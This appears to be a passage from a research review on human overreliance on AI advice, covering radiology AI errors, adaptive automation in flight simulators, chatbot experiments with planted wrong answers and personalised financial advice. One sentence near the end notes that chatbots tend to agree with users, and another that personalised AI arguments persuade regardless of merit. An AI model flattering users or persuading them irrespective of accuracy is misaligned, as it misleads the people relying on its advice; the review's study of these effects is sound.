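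The AI's errors mattered more. When its prediction was within 20 points of the reference value, seeing it improved readings by 0.68 points. When it was more than 80 points off, seeing it made them 16.8 points worse. Errors that large were very rare, but smaller errors above 20 points also did harm on average. The prediction was within 20 points in roughly four-fifths of readings, and showing only those predictions would have reduced the average error by about 0.55 points, half a point more than showing all of them. By this estimate, perfect knowledge of the AI's errors would help nearly three times as much as perfect knowledge of the radiologist. Nobody has such knowledge, and the estimate assumes that the errors themselves did the harm, though the kinds of case on which the AI errs may also have contributed.

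The direction of an error mattered too. Predictions that were 20 to 40 points too low improved readings by 2.7 points, while predictions that were too high by the same amount worsened them by 2.9 points. A system that hid every inaccurate prediction would therefore hide some helpful ones, which is a point in favour of Giacchetta and colleagues' value-of-information rule.

### Regression to the mean

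The finding about skill depends on a precaution against regression to the mean: extreme results are partly luck, and the luck usually doesn't repeat. Suppose two radiologists are equally good, with a true average error of 10 points, and the AI has no effect on either of them. On the X-rays they read without AI, one is unlucky and averages 13, and the other is lucky and averages 7. With AI, each can expect to average 10, so the AI would seem to have helped the unlucky reader by 3 points and harmed the lucky one by 3.

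When the researchers measured skill and benefit on the same cases, each extra point of error without AI appeared to add about 0.36 points of benefit from using it (p < 0.001). When they measured skill on one set of cases and benefit on another, the relationship was no longer significant. A hospital that relied on the first result would have given the AI to its weakest readers without good evidence that they benefit more from it.

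Sorting users by overreliance creates the same problem. In the earlier invented population, half of the users accept 80% of wrong advice and half accept 20%. Users who accept wrong advice on both of two probe questions have a measured rate of 100%, but on average they will accept about 76% of later wrong advice, even if their assistance doesn't change. A company that gave these users a new warning and compared their behaviour before and after would see a drop of about 24 percentage points that the warning hadn't caused. Randomly assigning users to policies after sorting them, as in the second alien-puzzle experiment, avoids this problem because the drop affects every policy equally.

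### Handing a task back to the pilot

*Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) tested a simple form of personalised assistance in a flight simulator. Over three half-hour sessions, participants did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engines. The system sometimes missed a malfunction, which participants were supposed to notice. Failing to notice resembles overreliance, because the person assumes the engines are fine when the system reports no problem.

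In one group, everyone took over engine monitoring from the automation for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In a second group, people took over only if they had been catching too few of the system's failures. A control group never took over. When the automation resumed, the first two groups caught significantly more failures than the control group.

*The Adaptive Function allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (Morrison, 1993) gives figures from an experiment with the same design and 18 non-pilots. Participants caught about 35% of the failures before the manual period and about 62% after it, whether everyone or only the poor monitors had been given manual control.

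So picking out the people who needed help did not improve the average. But with 18 people in three groups, the experiment could have detected only a very large difference. The cut-off for the selective group was also high, at a detection rate of 57% compared with an average of 35%. Most of that group probably fell below it and took over the task, so the two groups probably had almost the same treatment.

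The benefit faded as the automated period went on, but in a further experiment a second manual period in the third session restored it. Experienced pilots, who caught more failures to begin with, also improved after ten minutes of manual control. In effect, a short period of No-AI made people better at catching errors later, and a bandit policy would not account for this delayed benefit.

Morrison also reports preliminary results in which performance was worse the more often the tracking task switched between the person and the computer. The drop seemed smaller when the person controlled the switches. A policy that picks a new type of assistance for every decision may similarly reduce performance.

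### Chatbots with tempting wrong answers

Chatbot assistance is always on demand, because the user decides when to ask for help and what to ask. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied this kind of assistance in three preregistered experiments at the Wharton School, with 1,372 people in all. They call adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny *cognitive surrender*.

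Participants answered seven questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each of which has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could use or ignore GPT-4o, which was available beside each question. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting one, chosen at random, with a short justification.

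The table shows how often participants were right in the first and third experiments. The last column covers only questions where they consulted the chatbot.

| Experiment | Right without AI | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong | Wrong AI answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 79.8% |
| 3, no reward or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 80.0% |
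| 3, reward and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 57.7% |

In the first experiment, participants consulted the chatbot on just over half of the questions. Their confidence in their answers averaged 77%, compared with 65% for people without the chatbot, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

The 80% acceptance rate overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were ones people tend to reach by themselves. Without AI, participants were wrong 54% of the time. If all of those errors matched the chatbot's wrong answer, and people who consulted the chatbot were typical, Tejeda and colleagues' formula implies that participants accepted the chatbot's answer in about 56% of the cases where their own would have been different. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence of harm, since it compares people with and without the chatbot.

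In the second experiment, half of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per question. They were less accurate than those without a limit, but accepted wrong answers about as often (72% versus 75%). On the alien puzzles, by contrast, timers clearly raised overreliance with AI-before. One possible reason for the difference is that consulting a chatbot takes time, so people in a hurry may skip it.

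In the third experiment, some participants received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers more than twice as often as the other participants, and followed its right answers slightly more often (92% against 88%). So they became better at telling good advice from bad, which delaying the advice generally fails to achieve. The treatment was the same for all of them. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. Wrong answers from the chatbot still lowered these participants' accuracy, from 64% when they worked alone to 46%.

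### Who accepted the wrong answers

Trust in AI was the most consistent predictor. In the first experiment, the odds of following a wrong answer were about 3.5 times as high for each standard deviation increase in trust, and trust also predicted following the chatbot in the second. However, participants answered the trust questions after the task, so their ratings may partly reflect how they had just used the chatbot. A system that classifies users in advance would have to measure their trust before the task.

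In the first experiment, people who scored higher on a short test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, were much less likely to follow wrong answers. This is probably partly because they were better at the questions themselves. Someone who has worked out that the ball costs 5 cents can reject an answer of 10 cents without being generally sceptical. In the second experiment, test scores didn't predict whether people followed the chatbot.

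Need for Cognition again had mixed results. In the first experiment, people high in it consulted the chatbot less, but when they did, they followed wrong answers about as often as anyone else (p = 0.41). When Shaw and Nave pooled all their experiments, people high in the trait were more likely to reject a wrong answer and find the right one. In the exercise-prescription study, by contrast, people high in Need for Cognition opened on-demand advice more than twice as often as people low in it. That advice came with facts to think about, while the chatbot offered a finished answer to a puzzle, which people who like thinking may not want. Anyone designing a policy that sorts users by this trait would have to work out what it predicts for each task.

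How often a person consults the chatbot is a simpler signal, and a system can record it without needing the right answers. In the second experiment, 315 of the 485 participants used the chatbot at least twice. Without a time limit, they answered 80.0% of the questions correctly when the chatbot was right and 20.4% when it was wrong. Participants who used it at most once did about equally well whether it was right or wrong.

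Withholding advice from frequent users would help them only on questions where the chatbot is probably wrong. They have the most to lose from its errors, but also the most to gain from its correct answers. Participants without the chatbot were right 46.9% of the time, so on these figures frequent users would answer more questions correctly with any chatbot that was right more than about 45% of the time.

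A single session can't show how regular use affects people's unaided ability. Shaw and Nave cite an observational study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) as evidence that doctors who repeatedly defer to AI can lose some of their unaided skill. Ibrahim and colleagues use "overdependence" to mean the habit of substituting AI for one's own judgement. They distinguish it from overreliance because either can occur without the other. For example, a user could become dependent on an assistant that never makes mistakes. An assistance policy based on an early estimate of the user's unaided ability would then become less accurate with each month of use.

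### Personalised advice in conversation

Chatbots already personalise their advice, but not to how much each user over-accepts it. In June 2026, ChatGPT introduced a feature that lets people connect their financial accounts and save "financial memories". According to Rahman and colleagues, OpenAI illustrated it with two ChatGPT answers to a request about saving money, one general and one using the person's location and salary. Details like these make advice more relevant to the user but don't measure how often the user accepts bad advice.

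In the stock-ranking experiment by Rahman and colleagues, arguments that used personal details changed more people's rankings. The experiment can't show whether they also increased reliance on wrong advice, because no ranking was wrong. But the AI argued for each of the six possible rankings equally often, so the personal details made its arguments more persuasive regardless of the ranking's merits. Such arguments might be just as persuasive for a bad investment, at least when its faults are hard to see.

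Disagreeing with the AI at first did little to protect people from its influence. Those whose first ranking was furthest from the AI's rated its advice as less correct, yet moved the greatest distance towards it. They also had the most room to move, and as a share of the distance available, they moved about as much as people who had started closer.

Experience may have mattered slightly more. Among self-described beginner and intermediate investors, 52% changed their ranking, compared with 39% of more experienced participants. That difference wasn't significant after correction for multiple tests, although the less experienced group reported feeling significantly more influenced. There was no clear sign that personal arguments affected one group more than the other, so the results give no reason to personalise only for beginners.

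### What a general assistant lacks

The policies tested on puzzles would be hard to transfer to a general assistant. Many requests have no agreed right answer, and Ibrahim and colleagues add that a chatbot's response may be only partly correct. Suppose a chatbot writes a travel plan with two factual errors, and the user corrects one but keeps the other. The overreliance rate is 50% if each error is counted separately and 100% if the response is counted as a whole. Often the system can't measure the rate at all, because it can't see what the user does after leaving the chat, such as which hotel they book.

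Puzzles and X-rays also have a fixed set of answers, unlike requests for career advice, so researchers can estimate how often a person would have made the AI's mistake alone. The user's own view may also shape the chatbot's advice, since chatbots tend to agree with the people they talk to. If someone writes that they want to leave their job, the chatbot encourages them, and they resign, their resignation is weak evidence that they relied on it. Asking for the user's opinion first, as in AI-after, would record their initial view, but the chatbot could then tailor its advice to that view.

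The system in the alien-puzzle experiment had information on which advice was wrong, but Ibrahim and colleagues report that language models can't yet express uncertainty reliably. One family of methods compares several of a model's answers to the same question and treats disagreement as a warning, but this misses any error the model makes every time. Users may also mistake a chatbot's fluency for accuracy.

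Testing chatbot users also raises the question of consent. Participants in the Wharton and stock experiments agreed to take part and learned about the deception afterwards. Unlike them or an airport screener, someone who asks a chatbot about the dose of a medicine hasn't agreed to be tested. A chatbot could offer voluntary practice questions and warn users that some of its answers will be wrong. But the results might apply only to the subject of those questions, and one person may ask about a tax form, a rash and a spreadsheet in the same evening.

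Programming is a more promising place to start, because tests can later reveal errors in code the user accepted. A system could learn from these errors without planting its own. Its record would still be incomplete, because code can pass its tests and still contain a security flaw. Ibrahim and colleagues give accepting insecure code as an example of overreliance.
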